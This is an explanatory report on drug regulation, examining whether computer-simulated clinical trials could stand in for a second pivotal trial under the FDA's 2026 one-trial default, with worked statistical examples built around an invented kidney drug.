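# Simulated trials in place of a second pivotal trial: would drug regulators accept them?

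## What would it mean to replace a pivotal trial with a simulation?

A pivotal trial is a late-stage test of a drug in human patients, meant to provide the main evidence for a regulator's decision to approve it. An in silico trial is a computer simulation that predicts how virtual patients would respond to a modelled treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long expected companies to submit two successful pivotal trials, in case the first result came from chance or bias. Some researchers and drug companies now propose replacing the second with an in silico trial.

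### How a drug reaches approval

Companies test new drugs in people in phases that generally get larger. Suppose a company is developing tarvolide, an invented daily tablet for chronic kidney disease, in which the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood over years. In Phase 1, the company gives tarvolide to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to learn how the body processes it and how much people can tolerate. In Phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred kidney patients and looks for side effects and early signs that the drug works. The FDA considers studies of this size too small to show whether a drug is beneficial, so Phase 3 tests this in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Phase 3 also provides most of the safety data. Phase 4 studies take place after approval.

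These figures come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, which also estimates that about 70% of drugs go on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that start Phase 1 get through all three phases. At least seven in ten of the drugs that looked good enough for Phase 3 go no further.

"Phase 3" and "pivotal" have slightly different meanings, though people often use them as synonyms. The eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, defines Phase 3 to include trials without a control group as well as those with one. "Pivotal" describes a trial's role in the application for approval, and the control group matters a great deal for that role.

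Suppose tarvolide's maker plans a pivotal trial with 1,000 patients over three years. Half get tarvolide, and the other half, the control group, get a placebo, an identical-looking tablet with no drug in it. Without a control group, it would be hard to tell what the drug did, because kidney patients' health changes anyway. Some decline slowly whatever they take, some do better because a trial brings closer medical attention, and a doctor who hopes the drug works may interpret a borderline result favorably. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains that the law requires "adequate and well-controlled" investigations because the drug's effect must be separated from such influences.

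Randomisation means that chance alone decides which patient gets which tablet. The two groups therefore differ at the start only by chance, in both measured and unmeasured characteristics, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Blinding keeps patients and doctors from knowing who takes which tablet. If the placebo patients lose 12 units of filtering capacity over the three years and the tarvolide patients lose 9, the estimated effect of the drug is 3 units, with a margin of error for chance.

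The regulator then has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. At the FDA, a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists reviews the company's data. The agency does not test the drugs itself, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, but a drug that meets this standard can still be refused if it does too much harm. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also weighs benefits against risks. Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision, according to the EMA's *Authorisation of medicines*.

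### How modellers build an in silico trial

*A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials* (Craig, Gevertz and colleagues, 2023) describes the work as a cycle in which modellers often have to redo an earlier step. It starts with a model of the disease. For tarvolide, the simplest adequate model is a straight line, in which a patient begins with some filtering capacity and loses *s* units of it every year, with *s* around 4 in a typical case. A more detailed model would represent factors such as scarring and blood pressure inside the kidney. But each added process brings numbers that modellers must estimate, and errors in those estimates spread into the predictions.

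Next comes a model of the drug, in two halves. Pharmacokinetics covers what the body does to the drug, that is, how its concentration rises and falls. Pharmacodynamics covers what the drug does to the body, which Craig and colleagues regard as the harder half. Say a patient takes 100 mg of tarvolide a day, absorbs all of it, and clears the drug from 100 litres of blood a day. The average concentration *C* then settles at 1 mg per litre. Say also that the drug can at best halve the yearly loss of kidney function, and that it achieves half of this best effect at 1 mg per litre. The two models together give

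yearly loss = *s* × (1 − 0.5 × *C* / (*C* + 1))

so that the typical patient loses 3 units a year on tarvolide instead of 4. Someone who clears the drug half as fast has twice the concentration and loses about 2.7.

Modellers take some of the numbers in such an equation from the literature and estimate the rest by fitting the equation to data. Preferably, they use data from untreated patients first, to estimate *s*, and then data from treated patients, to estimate the effect of the drug. Often the data are not enough to determine every value. Craig and colleagues give the example of a model of cancer immunotherapy in mice, for which two different sets of values fitted 31 days of tumour measurements almost equally well but gave very different predictions beyond that period. A six-month Phase 2 trial of tarvolide would leave similar uncertainty, since a drug that keeps working for three years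 and a drug that wears off after one year could both fit the results.

Once the equations are ready, the modeller creates the virtual population. Each virtual patient is a set of numbers, which here are a starting capacity, a rate of loss, a clearance and a sensitivity to the drug. The computer draws many such sets at random and throws out those that give biologically implausible results. From the rest, it picks a group that as a whole resembles real patients, though a virtual patient need not match any particular person. *Leveraging quantitative systems pharmacology modeling for elranatamab regimen optimization*, a study of a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, started from 10,000 random sets and ended with virtual populations of about 120 patients each, whose summary statistics matched those of patient groups in two real trials.

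The simulation also includes the trial's protocol, the written plan that sets who may enter, who gets placebo and how often the clinic measures kidney function. It also accounts for how many people forget their tablets or drop out. The computer simulates three years of the trial, and statisticians analyse the output much as they would analyse a real trial. They can repeat the simulation a thousand times with new virtual patients and count how often tarvolide beats placebo. They can also run the same three years of a virtual patient's life twice, once on tarvolide and once on placebo, which no clinic can do.

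### Mechanistic, statistical and machine-learned models

Model-informed drug development (MIDD) means using modelling and simulation to generate evidence for decisions about a drug. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), a guidance that regulators and industry experts from several regions wrote together, gives a long, open-ended list of methods. Most of the methods that matter for simulated trials fall into three groups, which differ in where the model's information comes from.

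Mechanistic models base their predictions on biology. A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model computes drug levels from the properties of organs, blood flow and the drug, and could estimate how much tarvolide builds up in a patient with poor liver function. Quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP) adds the disease process and the drug's action on it, so a QSP model of tarvolide would follow the chain from the drug's molecular target to the scarring of kidney tissue. Modellers can use mechanistic models to make predictions about situations nobody has tried yet, but those predictions are only as good as the biology in the equations, which is incompletely understood for many diseases.

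Statistical models are built from trial results. The main example is the exposure–response model, which relates the amount of drug in the body to its effect. The tarvolide equation above is one, if the modellers took its shape and numbers from the Phase 2 patients. Such a model need not include an explanation of why the drug works. Its predictions are reliable within the range of doses that people took and much less reliable outside it.

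Machine-learned models find patterns in large collections of patient data and rely less on theory about what those patterns should be. A company could train one on the records of 50,000 past kidney patients and use it to predict how a new patient will probably decline, given her age, blood tests and history. A model that predicts what will happen to one real patient under a stated treatment is a digital twin of that patient. *Virtual Patients in Clinical Trials for Drug Development* (Kleeberger, 2025) reserves the term for replicas of real people that take in new clinical data as it arrives, while *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (van der Schaar, Peck and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to models of whole populations. The latter paper adds that digital twins were traditionally mechanistic, and that learned ones, which draw on health records, genetic data and wearable devices, are newer.

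A learned twin alone can predict only how a patient would do without tarvolide, because none of the 50,000 past patients took it. To predict how she would do with the drug, the modellers must add data from tarvolide's own trials, a mechanistic model of the drug, or both. Combining methods is common in any case, and the FDA expects companies to address the weakness of each method they use. In M15 it mentions knowledge gaps for mechanistic models and, for machine learning, overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones.

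### A ladder of uses

Any of these models can be put to modest or very ambitious uses, which can be roughly ranked by how much human evidence each removes. In M15, the FDA defines model influence as the weight of a model's output in a decision relative to the other evidence, and generally considers it high when the model is the only support. Influence tends to be higher for uses that remove more human evidence.

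At the lowest level, simulation helps to plan a trial without replacing any human evidence. Tarvolide's maker simulates its pivotal trial with 600, 800 and 1,000 patients, finds that the two smaller versions would too often miss a real effect, and recruits 1,000 people.

A company can also use a model to choose the dose. Suppose Phase 2 tested 50 mg and 200 mg. The equation above predicts that 100 mg would give three-quarters of the benefit of 200 mg at half the exposure, so the company tests 100 mg in the pivotal trial, even though no Phase 2 patient took that dose. This avoids the need for a dose-finding group of perhaps a hundred people, and the pivotal trial will still show whether the dose was a good choice. The elranatamab modelling was of this kind.

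The model can play a larger role by making the analysis of a real trial more precise. Before treatment starts, a digital twin of each participant predicts how much kidney function that person would lose on placebo. Statisticians adjust for these predictions when they estimate the drug's effect, a method called prognostic covariate adjustment. The trial might then need about 850 patients to reach the precision it would otherwise get from 1,000. All 850 are real patients, and they are still randomly assigned to the drug or placebo.

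The next use replaces control patients with simulated ones. The company might give tarvolide to 500 people and placebo to only 250, and use digital twins of the treated patients to predict how each would have done on placebo. Van der Schaar and colleagues favour partly virtual control groups of this kind. If the company drops the real controls altogether, it can no longer randomise patients, and the trial becomes much like an externally controlled one, which compares treated patients with a group from outside the trial, such as past patients. The FDA warns in its draft guidance that externally controlled trials often have a high potential for bias, because the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the drug. Doctors would still observe what happens to the 500 people who take tarvolide.

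On the top rung, the second trial has no real patients. The company has completed one pivotal trial of tarvolide. Instead of running a replicate pivotal trial, which would test the same claim again independently, it simulates one with 500 virtual patients on tarvolide and 500 on placebo. Any benefit in the virtual tarvolide group comes from the drug model, and at least some of that model's numbers come from data on people who took tarvolide in the earlier trials.

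The rest of this report is about this top rung. Van der Schaar and colleagues, a group from universities, consulting firms and drug companies including AstraZeneca, GSK and Sanofi, support it, arguing that digital twins could make the replication of pivotal trials obsolete. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced for the FDA that its default would now be one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". In the United States, a simulation would therefore usually have to qualify as confirmatory evidence rather than as a second trial.

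## Why did the FDA ask for two trials, and what does it ask for now?

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. That year Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to also require "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The definition doesn't specify a number, but "investigations" is plural, and the FDA took it to mean at least two trials.

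The agency also had a scientific reason, which it described in a 1998 guidance as "the need for independent substantiation of experimental results". *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* quotes this phrase and gives the recent example of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker ran two identical Phase 3 trials, and one came out positive and the other negative. Had the company run only the positive trial, nobody would have known how fragile the result was. (The company had stopped both trials early because they seemed bound to fail, and it found the positive result in a later analysis.) The FDA still approved the drug in 2021 through accelerated approval, which can rely on a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as a scan or blood test that doctors expect to predict a real benefit.

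Congress had already loosened the rule before the 1998 guidance. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 kept the old definition but also allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", if it decides that these are sufficient. Because the Act uses the word "may", a company has no right to approval on these terms. Congress did not define "confirmatory evidence", so people can now argue about whether a simulation qualifies.

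In the 1998 guidance, the FDA explained when one new trial would be enough. Sometimes trials of the same drug at other doses, in other age groups or in a related disease could provide the additional evidence. In other cases a single large trial could be enough by itself. The FDA mostly reserved this for trials that showed an effect on death or on serious, irreversible harm, where it could be unethical to give another group of patients a placebo just to confirm the result. It looked for a trial run at many hospitals, with no single hospital producing most of the effect, and for similar results across different kinds of patient. It also looked for "a statistically very persuasive finding", a phrase that *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* quotes from the FDA's criteria. The result had to be considerably stronger than the two-sided significance level of 0.05 normally required of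 each of the two trials. At that level, a drug with no effect would produce a difference that large, in either direction, at most 5% of the time.

### How many approvals rested on one trial before 2026

The exceptions became common. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, examined FDA review documents for new drugs and biologics (drugs such as antibodies, which come from living cells) approved in three periods. They counted each approved use separately and had full details of the pivotal trials for 293. The share of these approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 60.3% in 2005–2007 and 52.8% in 2015–2017, so approvals on one pivotal trial rose from about one in five to almost half.

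This partly reflects a change in what companies were developing. Cancer accounted for 10.8% of the approved uses in the first period and 27.1% in the last, and the share for rare diseases tripled. The median size of a pivotal trial also grew from 277 patients to 467, so a single trial in 2016 was often more informative than one in 1996. But fewer of the later trials were randomised, and the share of approvals that rested entirely on trials without a comparison group rose from 4% to 17%.

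Later counts, which use somewhat different methods, show the trend continuing. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) found 75 pivotal trials for the 49 new drugs of 2020, and more than half of the drugs had only one, according to BioPharma Dive. In 2024, 66% of new drugs had only one pivotal trial, according to a count by the research firm AgencyIQ cited in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) counted every study linked to a new drug, pivotal or not, and found a steady decline since 2016.

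The averages combine fields that differ widely. In cancer, approvals based on two trials had almost disappeared. *Association between control group therapy and magnitude of clinical benefit* covers 164 approvals for solid tumours between 2012 and 2021 that had at least one randomised trial, and 158 of them (96%) had exactly one. Kristen Hege, a former head of early cancer development at Bristol Myers Squibb, told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. One trial was also usual when a company sought a new use for a drug already on the market. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies* reports that 15.8% of the added uses the FDA approved from 2017 to 2019 had two or more pivotal trials, compared with 44.0% of the same drugs' original approvals.

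The FDA still normally expected two trials for new drugs against common conditions, such as psychiatric, metabolic and immune diseases. Patients with these conditions are easier to find, and millions of people may take the drug. Tarvolide's maker would have planned for two trials.

### What Prasad and Makary announced

In December 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told STAT in an interview that one trial would become the default (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). He and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's center for biologics, explained the change in full in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 18 February 2026. They wrote that the FDA would from then on base approval of novel products on one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence.

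The 1997 law already allowed this. The new default shifts the burden of making the case from the company to the FDA, according to *One and Done*, a note by the law firm Gibson Dunn for drug companies and investors. Before, a company that wanted to run a single trial had to persuade the FDA that a second was unnecessary or infeasible. Now the company can plan on one, and the FDA needs a reason to ask for another.

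Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial protects against luck. By their figures, it cuts the chance of a false positive for an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they object that companies now rarely test substances they know so little about. The developer of a modern drug often knows which molecule the drug acts on, and can check in patients whether it reaches that target and changes the measurements it ought to change. They think a fluke is much less likely if the trial result agrees with all this. The argument is reasonable, but the FDA's own estimate that only 25 to 30% of drugs get past Phase 3 counts against it, because presumably most of the drugs that failed also had a plausible mechanism and encouraging early measurements.

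The article's main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it brought patients' blood counts under control. Deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that the change is visible in national cancer statistics, and in Sweden patients' life expectancy recovered. Few drugs work this well, and the FDA hardly needed a second trial to recognise one that did. Drugs with modest effects are harder to judge, such as tarvolide, with its effect of 3 units of kidney function over three years.

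Prasad and Makary also cite money and time. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and suggest that lower development costs would weaken the industry's justification for high prices. They expect reviewers to examine one trial more closely than they could examine two. They think the one-trial default is worth announcing even though the FDA already applied it to many drugs, because defaults influence how people and institutions behave.

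They say that confirmatory evidence can include mechanistic science, data from a related disease, animal models, information from other drugs of the same class, real-world evidence (data from ordinary medical care) and a second adequate and well-controlled study. The list does not include simulation, and the article does not mention modelling or digital twins. The list is open-ended, so the omission does not exclude them. But every item on it is ultimately something that people observed in patients, animals or the laboratory, whereas a simulated trial would be an inference from such observations.

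The FDA may still ask for additional trials if the drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific", so that biology gives little reason to expect the particular benefit seen in the trial. It may also do so if the outcome is labile (fluctuates a lot by itself), short-term or a surrogate, or if the trial has some limitation or deficiency.

Tarvolide could easily fall under these exceptions. Its trial measures filtering capacity, which is a surrogate for what patients care about, whether their kidneys fail. Imatinib's blood counts were also a surrogate, and the paper evidently accepts that a strong enough effect with a clear enough mechanism can make up for that, though it doesn't specify how strong or how clear. The exception about mechanisms is a particular problem for simulation, because modellers would also struggle to write equations for a drug that acts in a vague or nonspecific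 way. The FDA would therefore be most likely to want a second trial when a mechanistic simulation would be least useful.

### What former FDA officials objected to

The most consequential critic was Richard Pazdur, who spent 26 years at the FDA, most prominently as its head of cancer drugs. He became director of its drug center in November 2025 and left the following month. BioSpace's *Just Agree to It* reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal* he had suddenly received a press release with a ready-made quotation in his name and a request to simply agree to it. The health department, which oversees the FDA, replied that Pazdur had been indecisive about the change and that the agency needed urgent reform. Two people inside the drug center told STAT that Pazdur and the reviewers also worried that a one-trial standard would make it harder for the FDA to insist on more evidence when it needed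 some. Makary told STAT that scientific staff supported the initiative and that it lowered no standards.

Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, mainly criticized how the decision was made. He asked who had taken part and what data they had used, and complained that "two guys wrote a two-page editorial" that would change how the whole agency reviews drugs. He said the FDA normally publishes draft guidance with such an announcement (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). He also wondered whether regulators abroad would follow the FDA, and whether anyone had consulted them.

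Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was milder. He told Al-Faruque that the other factors in the article were reasonable and that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supportive evidence. His main concern was that the article was too short to include all the clarifications a policy needs. He added that many of the large heart trials he had worked on as an academic had each essentially met the statistical standard of two trials.

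Makary similarly told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. That is true if the trial is large enough and the FDA holds it to a stricter significance level. But the February article doesn't set a stricter level for a single trial, so a company could read it as permission to drop one of its two planned trials and run the other unchanged.

Harpreet Singh, a former director of an FDA cancer division, questioned whether the experience with cancer drugs carries over to other fields. She told BioSpace that in diabetes or high cholesterol, the patient populations are much larger, and even one big, well-controlled trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), similarly argues that single trials worked in oncology because the drugs had large, rapid effects on validated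 surrogates and a well-defined molecular mechanism. In COPD the biology is only partly understood, researchers have few well-validated biomarkers, and a drug in development has an estimated 16% chance of reaching the market, the lowest of 11 disease areas.

Prasad and Makary had anticipated the charge that they were relaxing standards. They answered that under the two-trial default the FDA approved plenty of drugs that later proved unsafe or ineffective, and that even four trials will mislead if they all share a poor control group or a dubious outcome. Both statements are true, and they show that a second trial doesn't fix bad design. But the critics were concerned about what a good second trial adds to a good first one, which this answer leaves open.

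### Whether the policy has outlived its authors

Makary and Prasad have both left the FDA. Makary stepped down on 12 May 2026 after 13 months, amid disputes over flavoured vapes, the abortion pill and rejected drugs for rare diseases, and Prasad had already left by then (Axios, *Marty Makary out as FDA chief*, 2026). Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, became acting commissioner but then resigned with effect from 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). His successor is Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who once worked in the FDA's medical device division and has been acting commissioner before. The White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post in November, and some analysts expect the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*,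 2026).

A policy that existed only in a journal article might not have survived this. Gibson Dunn had warned in its note for investors that the FDA could reverse the default at any time, without any formal process, because it appeared in neither a guidance nor a regulation.

In July the FDA disavowed other policies of Makary's. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, had complained that the FDA was breaking its own rules by making policy through articles and podcasts. Diamantas replied that two articles by Makary and Prasad, one about a type of cell therapy for cancer and the other about personalised treatments for very rare diseases, did not represent FDA policy. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) does not list the one-trial article among those disavowed, but the FDA did not publish the letter. BioCentury's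 *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) describes companies and investors as left unsure what to do.

The one-trial default had firmer support by then. On 24 June, after both authors had left, the FDA issued draft guidance on substantial evidence, which widens the circumstances in which it expects one trial plus confirmatory evidence to be enough. The comment period closed on 22 September. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column of 3 December by two outside advisers to the industry, treats the default as still in force and cites the draft as support for it. The draft does not bind the FDA, and a new commissioner could still let it lapse, but the agency issued it through the process that Pitts and DeGette wanted it to use.

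It is harder to tell whether reviewers now behave differently, because the published counts of single-trial approvals stop at 2024 and a drug whose pivotal trial began after February 2026 will take years to reach a decision. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA would probably still want two trials for common diseases and that the number of approvals based on one trial might not rise much. Singh advised companies that have the money for two trials, and an agreement with the FDA to run them, to carry on. Others suggested asking the FDA for a formal meeting. At such a meeting, tarvolide's maker would need to find out whether the agency will accept a single trial with a surrogate outcome, and what it would count as confirmation.

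## What does a second trial add, and what does it cost?

Suppose tarvolide does nothing and its maker runs the 1,000-patient pivotal trial. At the usual significance level, chance alone makes the two groups differ enough to look like an effect 5% of the time, and half of those differences favour the drug. A useless drug therefore passes one trial 2.5% of the time, or 250 times in 10,000. The probability that it passes two trials is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000. This multiplication is valid only if the trials are independent, as *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) assumes, so that luck in one doesn't affect the other.

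The two-trial rule also rejects some drugs that work. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size, and many companies aim for 90%. If a drug has an effect of that size, two such trials both succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so almost one such drug in five fails the rule.

Suppose that of 1,000 drugs entering Phase 3, 300 work and 700 do not. If each drug had a single trial, 270 of the working drugs and about 17 of the useless ones would pass. A second trial would screen out nearly all of those 17, but also 27 of the drugs that work. It may still be worthwhile, because a useless drug can stay on the market for years once the FDA has approved it, while a company can test a drug again after a near miss. But if chance were the only danger, the case for a second trial would not be very strong.

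### One large trial instead of two

A company can also get the same protection against chance from one larger trial. Suppose tarvolide's maker puts all 2,000 patients into a single trial, and the FDA holds that trial to the 0.000625 level. A useless drug is then as unlikely to pass as it would be with two trials, but a drug that works passes about 91% of the time instead of 81%.

The calculation depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated effect. Say tarvolide's true effect is 3 units of filtering capacity. A trial of 1,000 patients has 90% power if its standard error is about 0.93 units. The estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 1.8 units, to be significant. Doubling the number of patients divides the standard error by √2, to 0.65 units. The stricter level requires 3.23 standard errors, which is now only 2.1 units. The true effect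 is 1.36 standard errors above that threshold ((3 − 2.11) / 0.654 = 1.36), so the estimate will exceed the threshold 91% of the time. A single trial with about 1,600 patients would match the 81% power of the two separate trials.

Two separate trials do worse because the rule reduces each result to a pass or a fail. *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* compares a drug whose two trials have p-values of 0.03 and 0.001 with one whose trials have 0.024 and 0.023. (A p-value is the probability that a useless drug would do at least this well.) Only the second drug passes. But if the trials are of equal size and statisticians pool them, the first drug's combined p-value is about 0.0002 and the second's is about 0.0025, so the drug that fails has much stronger evidence. *The harmonic mean χ² test to substantiate scientific findings* (2019) proposes a compromise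 that combines the two results into a kind of average that depends mostly on the weaker one. At the same false-positive rate as the two-trial rule, its power is 4 to 7 percentage points higher.

### Faults that a larger trial repeats

All of this assumes that chance is the only source of error. Clinics estimate filtering capacity from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Suppose tarvolide is useless but interferes with the trial laboratory's creatinine test, so that treated patients seem to retain 2 units more filtering capacity than they do. The drug would then pass the 1,000-patient trial 58% of the time.

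A larger trial does not help. At the stricter significance level, the useless drug passes 43% of the time with 2,000 patients and 86% of the time with 4,000. More patients make the estimate more precise but do not remove its bias. The drug would pass a second trial of 1,000 patients at a laboratory with a different creatinine test only 2.5% of the time, and would pass both trials 1.4% of the time.

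Many other faults can affect one trial but not another. Staff at some hospitals may guess who is taking the drug, more patients may drop out of one group than the other, or a programmer may make a mistake in the analysis. Running a large trial at many hospitals gives some protection, but the hospitals all follow the same protocol and usually send their data to the same people for analysis.

The choice of patients can mislead in a similar way. Suppose tarvolide preserves 6 units in patients whose kidney disease comes from diabetes and none in everyone else. A trial of 2,000 patients, half of each kind, would find an average effect of 3 units and pass the drug 91% of the time. If the company ran a separate trial for each group, the trial in patients the drug doesn't help would succeed only 2.5% of the time. *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* shows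 that when a drug works in only one of two populations, the two-trial rule passes it at most 2.5% of the time, while the probability for a pooled trial can approach 100%. Whether passing the drug is an error depends on the claim, because the average benefit is real but a doctor would be wrong to rely on it when treating a patient without diabetes.

A second trial catches these problems only if it differs from the first in the relevant way. If both tarvolide trials use the same creatinine test, the useless drug passes both 34% of the time. The FDA has suggested that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones. Companies still often run identical trials, which protect well against chance and local mistakes but poorly against a flaw in the shared design.

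### Matching trials that disagreed

The two identical trials of aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug, were EMERGE, with 1,638 patients, and ENGAGE, with 1,647. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 78 weeks. The main outcome was the score on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse. After stopping both trials early, Biogen, the drug's maker, found a positive result in EMERGE. Scores in that trial rose by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, so the drug seemed to slow the decline by 22%. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did 0.03 points worse than those on placebo.

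Biogen's researchers offered two explanations. The company had raised the target dose for some patients partway through, and because ENGAGE had recruited faster, fewer of its patients got the full dose. ENGAGE's high-dose group also happened to include more people with unusually rapid decline. When they left out the first 800 patients to enrol, the drug seemed to slow decline in both trials, by 24% in EMERGE and 29% in ENGAGE. But they did this analysis after seeing the results, and it can't separate the two explanations because most of the rapid decliners were among the early patients.

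The FDA's staff disagreed about how to interpret this. The agency argued in its briefing document that ENGAGE did not undo the result of EMERGE, but its statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial, according to *Biogen's Aducanumab* in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. The outside advisers sided with the statisticians, concluding that EMERGE could not be judged separately from ENGAGE, which had failed (Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review*). Their caution has a statistical basis, because if a company may run two trials and count whichever succeeds, a useless drug passes almost 5% of the time, about twice as often as with one trial.

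Chance alone may explain the disagreement. Judging by the published margins of error, two trials of the same drug would differ this much by chance about one time in twenty. A strict rule requiring a single trial to reach the 0.000625 significance level would also have stopped aducanumab, because EMERGE alone falls well short of it. Pooled, the two trials show an average benefit of about 0.18 points, which is not significant even at the ordinary level. Aducanumab is therefore as much an argument for a stricter significance level as for a second trial. The FDA required a further trial after the approval, but Biogen terminated it, according to *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*.

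The lupus trials of baricitinib are a better test of the FDA's new default. In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, and baricitinib blocks some of the signals involved. A Phase 2 trial with 314 patients went well, and later analyses of it found that the drug lowered several markers of the disease in the blood (*Janus kinase inhibitors in systemic lupus erythematosus*). Two Phase 3 trials with identical designs followed, with 760 and 775 patients. In the first, 57% of patients on the higher dose improved, compared with 46% on placebo. In the second, the figures were 47% and 46% (*An update on clinical trials for cutaneous lupus erythematosus*). A comparison of the patients in the two trials found nothing to explain the difference, and the drug's development for lupus ended (*Lupus clinical trials and the promise of future therapies*).

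If the company had run only the first trial, it would have had a significant pivotal result, an encouraging Phase 2 trial and blood markers that fitted the drug's mechanism. That is close to what Prasad and Makary describe as a sufficient case. A careful reviewer might still have hesitated, because the first trial missed all its secondary outcomes and its p-value was not far below the usual threshold.

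When two trials disagree, the second may be the misleading one. Regeneron and Sanofi tested itepekimab, an antibody for COPD, in two trials with a total of about 2,100 former smokers. Injections every two weeks reduced flare-ups by 27% in the first trial and by 2% in the second, according to Regeneron's *Itepekimab Met Primary Endpoint in One of Two Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (2025). The company noted that patients in both trials had fewer flare-ups than expected, which lowered the trials' power. A year later the disagreement was still unexplained (Clinical Trials Arena, 2026), but AstraZeneca's tozorakimab, an antibody against the same target, had succeeded in two replicate trials. This makes it more plausible that itepekimab works too, although the two antibodies are different drugs. Even if each trial has 90% power, two trials of a working drug produce exactly one success 18%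 of the time, so a split result does not prove that the drug is useless.

A second trial can also correct the estimate of a drug's effect. MoonLake Immunotherapeutics ran two identical trials of sonelokimab for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease. Similar shares of patients responded to the drug, 34.8% in the first trial and 35.9% in the second. But the placebo response was 17.5% in the first and 25.6% in the second, according to Clinical Trials Arena, so the apparent benefit fell from 17 percentage points to 10. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance under the main method of analysis. The drug may well work, but the first trial alone would have led doctors to overestimate its benefit.

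Nobody can work out how often matching trials disagree from these individual cases, or from the FDA's larger collection, *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017). The collection covers drugs, vaccines and devices with promising Phase 2 results that Phase 3 did not confirm. Effectiveness was the problem in 14 cases, safety in one and both in seven. The FDA picked the cases from a larger pool and did not try to establish why each product failed. It also compared Phase 2 trials with Phase 3 trials, rather than matching trials with each other. Phase 3 trials are usually larger and longer, and often measure different outcomes. Bitopertin, for example, reduced some symptoms of schizophrenia by 25% in an eight-week trial with over 320 patients, but two Phase 3 trials that followed patients for a year or more found no significant benefit. Such cases show how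 misleading early human evidence can be, which matters when modellers build a simulation from it.

In one of the 22 cases, two similar randomised trials did have conflicting results. They tested a patch containing capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot, against nerve pain from HIV. Pain relief was significant in the first trial but not in the second. The FDA had already approved the patch for nerve pain after shingles, so there was evidence from a related condition, but in 2012 its advisers agreed that the two trials did not provide substantial evidence for the new use.

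### More patients and rarer harms

A second trial also provides more information about safety. Suppose tarvolide causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. With 500 people on the drug, the first trial has a 39% chance of including at least one case. With 1,000 people on the drug across two trials, the chance is 63%. One case would not be enough to show that the drug was the cause, but the FDA would know to watch for more. A single trial with 1,000 people on the drug would do equally well, because the chance depends on the number of patients rather than the number of trials. A simulation would add nothing about safety, because virtual patients have only the side effects that modellers put into the model.

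An advantage of separate trials is that one can expose false reassurance from the other. In the first itepekimab trial, adverse events led to death in 1% of patients on the drug and 2% on placebo. In the second, the figures were 3% and 2%. Someone who saw only the first trial might have thought the drug saved lives, but the two together suggest no clear difference. Dermatology Times' *FDA Feedback Supports BLA Pathway for Sonelokimab in HS* (2026) reports that the FDA also wanted the second sonelokimab trial in the application for its safety data, whether or not it helped to prove effectiveness.

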